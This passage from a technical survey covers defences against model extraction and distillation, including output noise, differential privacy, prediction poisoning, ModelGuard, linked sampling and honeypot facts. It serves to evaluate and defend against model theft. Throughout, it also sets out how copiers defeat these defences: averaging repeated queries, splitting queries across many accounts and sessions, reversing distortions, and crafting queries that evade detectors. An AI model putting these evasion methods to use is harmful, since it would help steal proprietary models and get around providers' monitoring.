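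The protection is stronger when few inputs are possible. If each of the four inputs were yes or no, there would be only 16 combinations. Even with all 16 answers, an attacker would still have a typical error of 0.05 in each weight. However, they would then have every answer any customer could receive, so they could compete without the weights.

### How Caliber sets the noise

*Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) studies random noise as a defence against surrogates. The defence is meant for accounts that a detector has flagged as possible copiers, and other customers get unchanged scores. For a flagged account, the service adds independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to each logit before it computes the probabilities.

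The right amount of noise depends on the model. In the four-answer example with logits of 2, 1, −1 and −2, the top two answers are 1 apart. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 leaves A ahead of B about 92% of the time, and noise of 1 does so about 76% of the time. If the gap were 10, neither would matter. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the noise relative to *S*, the median gap between a model's top two logits:

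*v* = σ² / *S*²

They then fit a curve relating *v* to the model's accuracy, so the owner can choose an accuracy and read off the noise that produces it. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, lowering accuracy to about 60% took noise of 1.44 for the network ResNet-20 and 3.14 for RepVGG-A2. When each model had its own curve, accuracy missed the target by about 1% on average. A provider can also use one curve for many models and measure only *S* for each new one, but on CIFAR-100 this raised the average error to 8.8% for models not used to fit the curve.

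### A bound for one input

Wang and colleagues prove how many queries it takes to remove the noise from the answer to a single input. Averaging *M* answers divides the variance of the noise by *M*, which leaves a relative noise of *v*/*M*. If the attacker can work with a relative noise of *v*_use, then

*M* ≥ *v* / *v*_use

For example, reducing a relative noise of 0.25 to 0.01 takes at least 25 queries. The bound applies to every method of estimating the logits from those answers, because none has a smaller worst-case error than the plain average.

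Extraction can take far fewer queries than this number multiplied by the number of inputs, because each answer also carries information about the scores for other inputs. In the linear example, fitting a model to 500 different queries reduced the typical error on all 500 inputs to a tenth of the noise. Doing the same one input at a time would take 100 queries per input, or 50,000 in total. Training a surrogate also uses this shared information. Wang and colleagues say that their bound does not cover extraction as a whole, and that the minimum number of queries for extraction under noise remains an open problem.

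### What copiers got from noisy scores

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 network on half of the CIFAR-100 training images. The copier had the other 25,000 images without their labels, sent each one to the network once, and trained a surrogate on the returned scores. The table gives the accuracy of the original network and of three surrogates. Each noise setting is the share of the original's accuracy that the owner meant to keep.

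| Noise setting | Original | ResNet-56 surrogate | ResNet-110 surrogate | VGG-16 surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 64.0% | 59.7% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Keep 95% | 60.7% | 57.8% | 59.5% | 60.2% |
| Keep 85% | 54.3% | 54.2% | 55.1% | 56.3% |
| Keep 75% | 47.2% | 49.3% | 50.2% | 51.5% |

At the strongest setting, every surrogate was more accurate than the answers it had learned from, as in the linear example. The original model's answers lost 16.8 points of accuracy, while the surrogates lost between 8.6 and 10.8. A legitimate customer whose account was wrongly flagged would therefore lose more accuracy than someone copying the model. The noise still did real damage to the surrogates, which it would not have done to a copy of a five-parameter model.

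The researchers then let the copier average several answers per image at the strongest setting. In this separate run, the surrogate reached 50.0% with one query per image, 54.3% with two, 56.9% with four, 59.2% with eight and 60.4% with sixteen. A surrogate trained without noise reached 60.5%, so sixteen queries per image removed almost all of the protection. When the noise depended only on the image, sixteen queries per image gave 50.3%, no better than one.

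Sending 16 queries for each of 25,000 images takes 400,000 queries, which would raise the bill from $12.50 to $200 at Google's 2016 price. Whether this deters anyone depends on what the model is worth. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a way to raise the copier's costs rather than prevent copying. They acknowledge that a determined copier can get around input-dependent noise by sending slightly altered versions of each input.

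A copier with plenty of images might do better to query new ones than to repeat old ones. *CREDIT* (2026), which presents a way to verify who owns a copied model, tested whether repeating queries could average out Gaussian noise under a fixed query budget. As repeats increased, the budget covered fewer distinct inputs and the surrogate got worse. *CREDIT* takes this as evidence that the noise withstands averaging, but it is also evidence that repeating queries is a poor attack. An owner should therefore test the defence against a copier who spends the whole budget on new inputs.

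### Flipped labels and multiple-choice answers

If a service returns only labels, the provider can add noise to the logits internally, which changes some of the labels. Wang and colleagues used this to reduce ResNet-110's accuracy to about 47%. A copier who queried each image once got a surrogate with 44.9% accuracy, compared with 60.5% without noise. Querying each image 64 times and taking a majority vote gave labels that were correct 63.1% of the time and a surrogate with 56.0% accuracy. Averaging thus took more queries than with scores and recovered less. However, the loss to customers is also harder to hide, because every changed label is a different answer, while scores can change without affecting the top answer.

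The researchers also tested a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The service returned the model's scores for the answer letters. The copier collected these scores for 12,042 questions and used them to train three smaller models from the same family, whose names give their size in billions of parameters.

| | Original | 0.5B surrogate | 1.5B surrogate | 3B surrogate |
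|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before copying | – | 44.1% | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| Copied without noise | 72.0% | 51.1% | 62.1% | 67.8% |
| Keep 95% | 68.2% | 48.9% | 61.7% | 67.9% |
| Keep 85% | 61.2% | 48.3% | 60.0% | 65.7% |
| Keep 75% | 53.1% | 46.4% | 58.6% | 62.9% |

At the strongest setting, the two larger surrogates were slightly worse than before training on any answers, while the smallest kept 2.3 points of its 7.0-point gain. At the mildest setting, the largest surrogate lost none of its gain, although the differences between neighbouring settings are small enough to be due to chance.

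These results are weaker evidence about commercial language models than the table might suggest. The copier sent each question only once, and repeating every question sixteen times would have taken just 193,000 queries. The noise also affected only the scores of a few answer letters, whereas the copying campaigns described earlier collected text. Wang and colleagues leave free text to future work, because errors in every token could compound over a long answer.

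Noise also does the most harm where customers most need accuracy. At the strongest setting, it changed 42.6% of labels on CIFAR-100 overall, but 72.8% in the 20% of cases where the top two logits were closest. In a medical service, these cases would be the borderline patients. Wang and colleagues advise against using the method in safety-critical services.

### What differential privacy can promise

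Differential privacy is a formal guarantee that random noise can provide, and vendors may offer it as a protection for models. Its usual purpose is to protect the people in a dataset. Let *D* and *D*′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record. A procedure *A* is ε-differentially private if, for every possible result *t*,

Pr[*A*(*D*) = *t*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D*′) = *t*]

With a small ε, the result is almost equally likely whether or not a person's record was included, so nobody can infer much about that person from the result.

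This guarantee doesn't make a model harder to copy. If an owner trains the linear model with differential privacy, the first weight might come out as 2.03 instead of 2. The five-query attack then returns 2.03, which is the weight the service uses. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023) likewise found that adding noise to the training data did not reduce extraction. Adding enough noise to explanations of the model's decisions could prevent extraction, but it harmed the explanations more than it hindered the attack.

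Noise on the outputs can support a different guarantee, about the model itself. Suppose the owner wants to hide whether the first weight is 2 or 2.01. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0), the two possible scores differ by 0.01. With noise of 0.1, one answer reveals almost nothing about which weight is right. But the average of 400 answers has a typical error of 0.005, half the difference, and the average of 10,000 has a typical error of 0.001, a tenth of it. Each query weakens the guarantee, so it must include a query limit.

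Adding noise is therefore not enough to claim differential privacy. According to Narasimhan, the claim also requires a definition of the two cases that should look alike, a proven bound on how much the answer can differ between them, and an account of every release. A buyer told that a model is "differentially private" should ask what the two cases are. If they are datasets that differ by one record, the guarantee does not cover extraction of the model's parameters.

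### Hiding the boundary between labels

*BDPL* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2019) adapted differential privacy to services that return only labels. Many attacks search for the boundary between two labels, so the defence adds noise only to the answers for queries near it. The owner chooses a distance Δ, and every input closer than Δ to the boundary is in a sensitive zone. To check whether an input is in the zone, the service shifts each of its values in turn by Δ in both directions and sees whether the label changes. This can take two extra runs of the model per value, or 1,568 for a small image of 784 pixels.

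Inside the zone, the service gives the wrong label with probability

1/2 − √(*e*^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2*e*^ε)

The defense stores each answer and returns the same one if the query is repeated. *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (2022) gives the settings used in the original tests as Δ = 0.125 and ε = 0.01. Under its formula, the defense returns a wrong label about 46% of the time with ε = 0.01 and about 16% of the time with ε = 1.

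Under the guarantee, called boundary differential privacy, an attacker who sees the noisy labels for two queries inside the zone can do little better than guess whether the true labels are the same. Zheng, Ye and colleagues say in *Protecting Decision Boundary of Machine Learning Model With Differentially Private Perturbation*, a longer version of the work, that the attacker can't find the boundary within the zone "no matter how many queries" they send.

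A guarantee about pairs is too weak to support this. With ε = 0.01, the model returns "yes" about 53.5% of the time for inputs on the "yes" side of the boundary and about 46.5% of the time for those on the "no" side. If an attacker sends 10,000 different inputs from a small region on one side, the share of "yes" answers will typically be within half a percentage point of its expected value, so the attacker can easily tell which side the region is on. Storing answers doesn't help, because the inputs are all different.

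The zone's sharp edges are another weakness. Suppose a model with one input changes its label at 0.3. With Δ = 0.125, the labels are reliable below 0.175 and above 0.425 and nearly random in between. The attacker can find both edges by checking where neighbouring inputs start to disagree, then take the midpoint as the boundary. Zheng, Ye and colleagues also describe a version without sharp edges, in which the noise fades gradually with distance from the boundary. The attacker can still average many nearby answers to find where "yes" becomes more likely than "no".

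Later papers found similar limitations. According to *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020), the 2019 experiments show an extraction rate of close to 90% with many queries. *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning* (2023) reports that without stored answers, the defence fails against an attack that floods the service with queries. For regression models, which return numbers, *Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (2020) proposes changing the privacy budget, and with it the amount of noise, over time. Boundary differential privacy measurably increases the number of queries an attacker needs near the boundary, but the owner still needs a query limit.

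### Noise against attacks on ReLU units

Nobody seems to have published a test of random output noise against a complete critical-point attack on a ReLU network. Noman and colleagues tested rounding but only discussed noise. They expect attackers to average out independent noise, and think the main question is how many queries this takes.

The slope formula from the section on exact weights gives a rough estimate of the effect of noise. It combines three outputs and divides by the step ε, so noise of σ in each output causes a typical error of about 2.4σ/ε in the change of slope. In the one-input network, the change of slope at *x* = 1 is 2. With a step of a millionth, noise of a millionth gives an error of 2.4, which hides it. No customer would notice noise that small, but an attacker can defeat it, like fine rounding, by taking a wider step. With a step of 0.1, the error falls to 0.000024.

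Noise of 0.01 is harder to avoid. With a step of 0.1, the error is 0.24, and the attacker needs about 600 repeats to reduce it to 0.01. If closely spaced kinks limited the step to 0.01, the attacker would need about 60,000 repeats. Noise should therefore protect a network with closely spaced kinks much better than one with long straight stretches. If each of the three million queries in the 2020 attack needed 600 repeats, the attack would take 1.8 billion queries and cost $900,000 at the 2016 price.

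That figure is only a rough guide, because an attacker who knows about the noise would change the method. Critical-point attacks already combine measurements from several points for each unit, as Wu and colleagues describe, so they could average over different inputs even if the noise depends on the input. An attacker could also avoid measuring slopes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* handles rounding errors by fitting many of the target's answers with a network that has more units than the target, then using that network's kinks as the starting point for one of the right size. The paper did not test this method against random noise.

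Related attacks give mixed evidence on whether noise stops an attacker who adapts to it. Random noise barely hindered Hasan and Vassilev's attack on smooth transformer layers once they adapted the step size. *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation* (2021) studied attackers who estimate slopes to make a model misclassify an image. Repeating each query was probably their best response to noise, but the paper judged the number of repeats impractical. An attacker who wants to recover a whole model may be willing to make more queries than one who wants to alter a single image. Until someone tests an adapted attack, an owner should assume that noise makes extraction harder by an unknown amount.

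### Setting a query limit

Adding noise reduces how much an attacker learns from each query, and a query limit caps how many queries they get. For the linear model with inputs between −1 and 1, noise with standard deviation σ leaves a typical error of σ/√*N* in each weight after *N* well-chosen queries.

| Total queries | Error in each weight, noise of 0.1 | Error in each weight, noise of 1 |
|---|---|---|
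| 100 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

An owner can use this to set the query limit by first deciding how large an error would make the recovered weights useless. If the answer is 0.1, noise of 1 allows at most 100 queries. Noise of 0.1 allows only one, which is too few for a usable service. Allowing 10,000 queries would require noise of 10, which is larger than most of the scores, so no useful combination of noise and query limit protects a model this small.

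Honest customers can also exceed the limit. A hospital that scores 100 patients a day sends 36,500 queries a year. If the four biomarkers vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.5, the hospital could use a year of ordinary patient records to estimate each weight to within about 0.001, despite noise of 0.1. The limit has to cover all the queries that a customer sends to one version of the model, because a daily cap alone lets an attacker continue the next day.

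No comparable formula exists for larger models, so the owner has to repeat the copying test described earlier with the planned noise added. The test should include both repeated and new inputs. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, a limit of 25,000 queries would have limited the copier's surrogate to about 50% accuracy, while 400,000 queries were enough to cancel the noise.

As in the copying campaigns, an attacker can get around a per-account limit by using more accounts. At 100 queries a day, one account would need eleven years to send 400,000 queries, but 4,000 accounts could send them in a day. More noise can't make up for this, because with 24,000 accounts the error in the attacker's estimate of the linear model's weights falls by a factor of about 155, and the owner would have to add about 155 times as much noise to restore the original error.

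### The limits of watching queries

A provider could try to recognise attackers from their queries and cut them off early. Critical-point attacks, for example, send many inputs that differ by tiny amounts, although the wider steps that defeat rounding and noise make this pattern less obvious. Detectors that look for similar queries also flag honest customers. Hooda et al., in *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch and analyse the trade-off with false alarms. They study attackers who try to cause misclassifications, but a provider looking for extraction faces the same kind of trade-off. Zheng, Ye and colleagues add that because customers can work together, the provider has to examine everyone's queries jointly, which produces many more false alarms.

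Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, asks whether defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries can be proved secure. A defence is complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from extracting the model. A proof is possible in principle. If the defence allows only queries that look like an honest client's, and no efficient method can learn the model from honest queries, then no efficient attacker can extract the model.

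The main result is that, for an important class of models, those that a decision tree of moderate size can represent, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness can also be sound. The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. In this problem, the solver sees many random strings of bits, each labelled with whether the same hidden set of positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Some of the labels are wrong, and the solver must find the hidden set.

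The attack in the proof builds on *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021). The attacker constructs queries that no efficient test can tell apart from ordinary random ones, but keeps secret information about how they were made and uses it to recover the model from the answers. The attacker prepares all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the detector works.

This rules out a general proof of security for such defences, but monitoring can still help, because the attacks that providers face today are much cruder than the one in the proof and a detector may catch them. The theorem also doesn't cover evidence from outside the queries, such as shared payment details. It doesn't apply to a fixed limit low enough to stop honest customers as well, because such a limit isn't complete. An owner who needs a firm bound on what one client can learn therefore has to restrict everyone's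 queries and prevent one client from posing as thousands.

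## Choosing distortions aimed at the copier's training

Random noise isn't tailored to how a copier uses the scores, and training on many answers averages much of it out. Since 2019, researchers have tried to get more protection for the same loss of accuracy by calculating how to change each answer. Most of their defences target the step in which the copier uses an answer to adjust the surrogate's weights.

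### Turning the surrogate's updates

After each answer, training moves the surrogate's weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. With the cross-entropy loss, each possible answer pulls the weights in its own direction, and the returned probabilities set the strength of each pull:

update ∝ Σ *p*ₖ *g*ₖ

Here *g*ₖ is the direction that raises the surrogate's log-probability for answer *k* fastest. Whoever sets the probabilities can therefore partly steer the training.

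The simplest surrogate for the four-answer model has only four parameters, its logits for A to D, and starts by giving each answer a probability of 0.25. The update to each logit is the returned probability for that answer minus 0.25. The original's probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01 give an update of (0.45, 0.01, −0.22, −0.24), which raises A's logit and lowers those of C and D.

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, proposed returning the probabilities that turn the copier's training update as far as possible from its true direction. They limit the harm to users by capping the total change in the probabilities at ε, where the largest possible change is 2. The method tries putting all the probability on each answer in turn, picks the answer that turns the update most, and shifts the true probabilities toward it until the change reaches the cap.

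In the example, the method picks D. With a cap of 0.2, the service returns 0.63, 0.23, 0.03 and 0.11, which turns the update by about 9 degrees. With a cap of 1, it returns 0.35, 0.13, 0.01 and 0.51, which turns the update by about 81 degrees but makes D the top answer, so the customer gets the wrong label. Orekondy and colleagues also describe a version that never changes the top label.

The owner doesn't have the copier's surrogate, so the method calculates the directions on a stand-in. A network with random, untrained weights worked best. In tests with 50,000 queries on MNIST, the defence reduced the accuracy of the strongest copying method from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the service's own accuracy fell by less than one point. On CUB200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species, the defence reduced the surrogate's accuracy from 65.1% to 41.9%, while the service lost two points.

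The defence slows the surrogate's training more than it reverses it. In one test, Orekondy and colleagues gave the defence the surrogate's weights. At settings that kept the service within 10% of its normal accuracy, the distortions turned the surrogate's updates by an average of 24.9 degrees from their original direction. The cosine of that angle is 0.91, so most of each update was still in the original direction.

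### Giving wrong answers to unusual inputs

A copier who lacks the kind of data that customers send has to query the model with something else, such as photographs of cats for a model that recognises dog breeds. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, used this to concentrate the harm on copiers. Their service mixes the true probabilities *f* with those of a second model *m*, which they trained to avoid the correct label:

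answer = (1 − α)·*f* + α·*m*, with α = 1/(1 + *e*^(1000(*c* − τ)))

Here *c* is the top probability in *f*, and τ is a threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the switch abrupt. With τ = 0.7, the answer is 99.995% true at *c* = 0.71 and 99.995% false at *c* = 0.69. The owner picks the highest threshold that keeps accuracy on ordinary inputs above a chosen minimum.

Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this lowered surrogates' accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for ordinary users by less than 0.5%. On Flowers-17, a dataset of 17 kinds of flower, the surrogate reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under prediction poisoning. The service's accuracy for ordinary users was about 91% under both defences, about seven points below the 98.2% it reached without a defence.

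Confidence can be low because an input is unlike the training data or because an ordinary input is hard to classify. A confidence threshold doesn't separate the two cases, so a hospital would receive deliberately wrong answers for some of its borderline patients. The harm grows with the threshold. In *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which tests a label-only attack against this defence, three increasingly strict settings reduced the service's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.6% to 91.2%, 89.1% and 85.1%. A copier who has ordinary inputs still receives mostly true answers.

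### Steering every update the same way

Prediction poisoning calculates a separate direction for each class, which is slow for a model with thousands of classes. It can also push the surrogate in opposite directions on successive queries, so that the distortions cancel out. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (Mazeika, Li and Forsyth, 2022) addressed both problems with gradient redirection. The owner chooses a direction *z* in the surrogate's weight space, and the service returns the probabilities that push each update as far as possible along *z*, within the same cap on total change.

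The best choice is easy to find. Each answer has a value, which measures how far its pull points along *z*. The service moves ε/2 of probability from the answers with the lowest values to the answer with the highest. Suppose C has the highest value, D the lowest and B the second lowest. With a cap of 0.2, the service takes 0.01 from D and 0.09 from B and returns 0.70, 0.17, 0.13 and 0. Mazeika and colleagues prove that this method gives the best possible result on the stand-in. Calculating the values takes about as long as running the stand-in three more times, however many classes there are.

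They used the same *z* for every query, so the distortions added up. They also trained the stand-in briefly on the copier's own queries, which assumes the owner has all those queries before answering. When the copier attacked a CIFAR-10 model with images of the same ten kinds of object, the surrogate's error rose from 9.0% to 16.4% and the service's error rose by one point. Prediction poisoning raised the surrogate's error to 12.6% for the same one-point rise in the service's error.

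### Grouping the answers

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against copiers who know how the service distorts its answers. The defence caps the total change and keeps the top label the same. One version, ModelGuard-W, is designed for copiers who train on the answers as received, and it moves those answers as far from the originals as the limits allow.

The other version, ModelGuard-S, minimises how much the returned answers reveal about the true ones. It keeps a list of reference answers for each label. If a new answer lies within the cap of one or more references, the service returns the oldest of them. Otherwise, it adds the new answer to the list and returns it unchanged.

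For example, the list for A might contain the answer 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. If a new input's true probabilities are 0.66, 0.27, 0.05 and 0.02, they differ from that answer by 0.08 in total, so with a cap of 0.2 the service returns the older answer. Repeating a query doesn't help the copier, because the oldest suitable reference doesn't change as the list grows.

Tang and colleagues tested this with a cap of 1, which allows the defence to make large changes. In the four-answer example, the service could return 0.35, 0.26, 0.34 and 0.05. A would be barely ahead of C, yet the total change would be only 0.70, still under the cap. Customers who use only the label would notice no difference, but the confidence figure would seriously mislead anyone who relies on it.

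### Undoing the distortion

A copier can ignore the scores and train on the labels, so a defence that never changes the top label can't protect a model better than returning only the label would. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, training on labels alone restored up to all of the surrogate's original performance against label-preserving defences. Prediction poisoning that could change labels still lowered the surrogate's performance by nine points. Kariyappa and Qureshi found that training on labels alone usually worked less well than training on the scores against their own defence, though it helped one kind of attack.

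A copier can also learn to reverse the distortion. In D-DAE, an attack from 2023, the copier trains small models of their own, applies the defence to those models' answers, and trains another network to recover the clean answers from the distorted ones. The copier then runs the service's answers through this network before training the surrogate.

Tang and colleagues added a stronger attack, in which the copier applies the defence to many possible clean answers, keeps those that produce the answer the service returned, and averages them. If only one clean answer fits, the copier has undone the distortion completely.

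The table gives the accuracy of surrogates of a CUB200 model whose own accuracy was 82.2%. The prediction poisoning and ModelGuard settings kept the model's labels unchanged.

| Defence | Copier trains on the answers as returned | On labels only | After D-DAE | Best of all attacks tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.1% | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Prediction poisoning | 49.9% | 49.1% | 60.9% | 71.2% |
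| Adaptive misinformation | 52.1% | 27.3% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| ModelGuard-W | 32.1% | 49.1% | 23.1% | 67.7% |
| ModelGuard-S | 53.0% | 49.1% | 45.5% | 55.6% |
| Rounding to one decimal | 63.3% | 49.1% | 46.1% | 66.3% |
| Returning only the label | 49.1% | 49.1% | 48.9% | 53.3% |

Prediction poisoning lowered a naive copier's score by 21.4 points, and D-DAE recovered about half of that loss. On Caltech256, a collection of 256 kinds of object, D-DAE recovered about five sixths of the loss. The reverse dictionary recovered nearly all of it on both datasets, and did the same against adaptive misinformation. The best attack removed more than nine tenths of the protection from ModelGuard-W, which looks like the strongest defence in the first column.

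Trying every possible clean answer would take too long, so Tang and colleagues' reverse dictionary tried only candidates close to the true one, which a real copier wouldn't know. The last column is therefore a pessimistic estimate for the owner. The D-DAE column is more realistic, but it can make a defence look better than it is, because against some defences the copier did worse with D-DAE than with no countermeasure.

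ModelGuard-S kept 86% of its protection on CUB200 and 69% on Caltech256. The protection lasts because ModelGuard-S maps many different clean answers to the same returned answer, so the copier cannot calculate which one was the true one. Rounding the output and returning only the label have the same property. The most durable of these defences is therefore a form of output restriction and no longer targets the copier's training. Unlike returning only the label, it still gives customers an approximate confidence.

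Repeating a query doesn't remove these distortions, just as it doesn't remove noise that depends only on the input, but a copier can average the answers to several slightly altered versions of an image. Against a label-only service, averaging raised the surrogate's accuracy from 49.1% to 53.3% on CUB200 and from 55.5% to 61.2% on CIFAR-100. It helped much less against prediction poisoning. Tang and colleagues left gradient redirection out of their comparison. Mazeika and colleagues tested gradient redirection against only one workaround, in which the copier keeps just the labels. That copier usually did worse than one who used the scores, but did better when the distortion was strong.

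### Altering how a language model samples

A text service usually returns no probabilities to distort, but the provider can still change which tokens it sends. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, favours tokens that, when a student model is trained on them, increase its loss on the tasks the copier cares about. If B were such a token in the four-answer example, the provider might raise its logit from 1 to 1.5. B's probability would then rise from 26% to 36%, and A's would fall from 70% to 60%. The text would still consist of tokens that are plausible under the provider's model.

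The provider has no access to the copier's student, so it uses a stand-in to identify harmful tokens and assumes that tokens which teach the stand-in badly also teach the real student badly. Every customer receives text from the altered distribution. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026) object in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* that this can lower the quality of the answers, but they give no figures for the loss and no test against a copier who adapts, for example by having another model rewrite the answers before training on them. As in the copying test described earlier, the student should also go through reinforcement learning before the comparison.

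### Making many accounts receive the same answer

Diao and colleagues propose a method that leaves each customer's answers statistically unchanged. It targets copiers who spread their questions over many accounts, as in the campaigns described earlier. The provider sorts questions into groups by meaning and counts how many questions from each group an account has asked. The group and the count determine the random numbers used to generate the answer.

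Suppose a random number below 0.70 selects A, one from 0.70 to 0.96 selects B, and a higher one selects C or D. In some group, the number for the first question is 0.83 and the number for the second is 0.12. A customer who asks the same question twice gets B and then A, as they might from an ordinary service. But if a copier asks it once from each of 50 accounts, all 50 get B. Independent sampling would have given the copier about 35 A's, 13 B's and two others.

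In the simplest version, where accounts request samples without asking questions, the copier's 50 accounts give it no advantage over one. The bound on the surrogate's error depends on the number of samples per account instead of the total, which makes it about seven times (√50) larger than it would be with the total. With real questions, the proof shows a benefit only if the copier's questions fall into far fewer groups than the copier has accounts. The proof therefore covers a copier who wants one narrow skill, but guarantees little against one who copies a model's general abilities.

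To test the method, Diao and colleagues had a large Qwen model answer ten wordings of each question, then trained smaller models on the answers. Related wordings received the same random numbers 70% of the time, to allow for errors in grouping.

| Test | Student | Before copying | Ordinary sampling | Linked sampling | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
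| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH (competition problems) | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

The copies lost a substantial part of their gains but kept more than half in every case. It would also be useful to compare them with a student trained on one wording of each question. If that student did as well as the students in the fifth column, the defence would have made nine tenths of the copier's queries worthless without making the remaining answers less useful.

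The method depends heavily on accurate grouping. In a separate experiment with image generators, Diao and colleagues scored the student's images by their statistical distance from real ones, so a lower score means better images. The score was 8.5 without the defence and only 9.2 with 70% of requests grouped correctly and 70% of the randomness shared. It rose to 21.1 when both figures were 90%, and to 29.8 when both were 100%.

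An ordinary customer with one account loses nothing, but a company or research group that sends similar questions from many accounts would get less varied answers. Diao and colleagues suggest giving such customers a separate form of access.

They varied the accuracy of the grouping but did not test a copier who tries to evade it. The obvious evasion, which they mention, is to send all similar questions through one account, because answers within an account stay independent. They consider it hard to discover the provider's groups, but a copier could sort their own questions by topic with a public model and give each account one topic. This should work well enough if the copier's topics are at least as broad as the provider's groups, though accounts limited to one topic might be easier to detect.

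### Sending the copier after useless facts

Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, target copiers who automatically choose each new question from names and concepts in earlier answers. For each field, such as medicine, they prepared 1,500 facts that are correct but useless to the copier, such as obsolete disease classifications. Each fact mentions three others. They kept only facts that gave almost no improvement to a test model trained on them.

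The service gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" or "explain", and the number of queries in the session. If the score is above 0.6, the service adds a sentence mentioning one of the useless topics to its normal answer. The copier's program sends a query about that topic, gets an answer that mentions three more, and uses its query budget on them.

With 500 queries to GPT-4.1, the defence reduced the surrogate's agreement with the original from 62.3% to 54.1% on medical exam questions, and from 44.0% to 37.8% on average over five tests in medicine, finance and law. The detector flagged none of 8,242 ordinary test questions. Dai and Dong calculate that an honest user who sends 50 long questions in one session, all containing the suspicious words, would reach a score of at most 0.57. By the same formula, the 72nd such question would take the score past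 0.6. A medical student could ask that many in an evening of revision, but the only harm would be an irrelevant sentence in some answers.

This defence was tested more thoroughly against copiers who adapt than the other text defences described here. It lowered the surrogate's agreement by 8.2 points when the copier did not adapt. Discarding answers that seemed off-topic increased the drop to 15.8 points, because it also removed useful ones. Rewriting queries to look less suspicious reduced the drop to 5.6 points. Splitting the 500 queries into 20 sessions reduced it to 1.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the defence gave almost no protection.

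The defence also had almost no effect (0.9 points) on a copier who sent ordinary-looking questions and ignored the names in the answers. The large campaigns described earlier operate in a similar way. The honeypot may therefore suit a specialised service that expects small automated attacks, but it would do little against campaigns of that size.

### Why the weights are a separate question

The experiments on all these defences measure a surrogate trained on the model's answers. Orekondy and colleagues state that they address the copying of a model's function. An attacker who wants the exact weights chooses special inputs and solves equations, so there are no training updates for the defence to redirect. The distortion affects this attacker only by adding error to the measurements, and error chosen to mislead training may be easy to avoid or remove.

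Adaptive misinformation, for example, would give false answers to many of the unnatural inputs that recovery attacks use. But where the model's confidence is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.7, the weight α on the false answer is about 10^−87. This is far below the rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic, so the attacker receives the exact true scores and can measure slopes there as usual.

ModelGuard-S has a similar gap, because it returns the first answer in each group unchanged. For example, the logistic model with four inputs might have a cap of 0.2 and an empty list of references. If an attacker finds five queries whose probabilities of "yes" are 0.55, 0.66, 0.77, 0.88 and 0.99, each answer is far enough from the others to start its own group. The attacker then gets five exact probabilities, which are normally enough to solve for the five parameters. With the cap of 1 used in the experiments,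 the attacker would get only one exact answer per label from this two-class model. An owner could close the gap by filling the lists in advance with answers to other queries.

Defences that preserve the top label also preserve the boundary between labels, so the label-only attacks on ReLU networks still work. The defences for generated text don't hide weights either. With linked sampling, one account can still estimate the model's probabilities by repeating a query, and the honeypot only adds sentences to otherwise normal answers.

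Tang and colleagues do prove a result about weights. If a copy with the same architecture gives answers with a higher loss than the original's, then

‖*w*_copy − *w*_original‖² ≥ (2/*M*) × (difference in loss)

where *M* limits how sharply the loss can curve. This means only that a copy with different answers must have different weights. If the attacker works out the true answers, the right-hand side is zero and the bound gives no protection. The proof also assumes a smooth loss, while the loss of a ReLU network has kinks.

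### What to demand of a reported result

The CUB200 results show that a vendor's figure for a naive copier is of little use. The owner should ask for the best result from several attacks that take the defence into account, including training on labels alone, averaging over altered inputs, and learning to reverse the distortion with the defence's own code. For text, the copier should also be free to rearrange questions among accounts and sessions. The share of the protection that survives, as calculated above for ModelGuard-S, is a useful summary.

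The vendor should report the harm to users both as lost accuracy and as the total change in the probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a defence can look almost harmless by one measure and do severe damage by the other. For instance, flattening all the probabilities towards equality leaves every label intact but destroys the information about confidence. Averages also hide which users are harmed, so the vendor needs separate figures for borderline cases and for unusual but honest customers.

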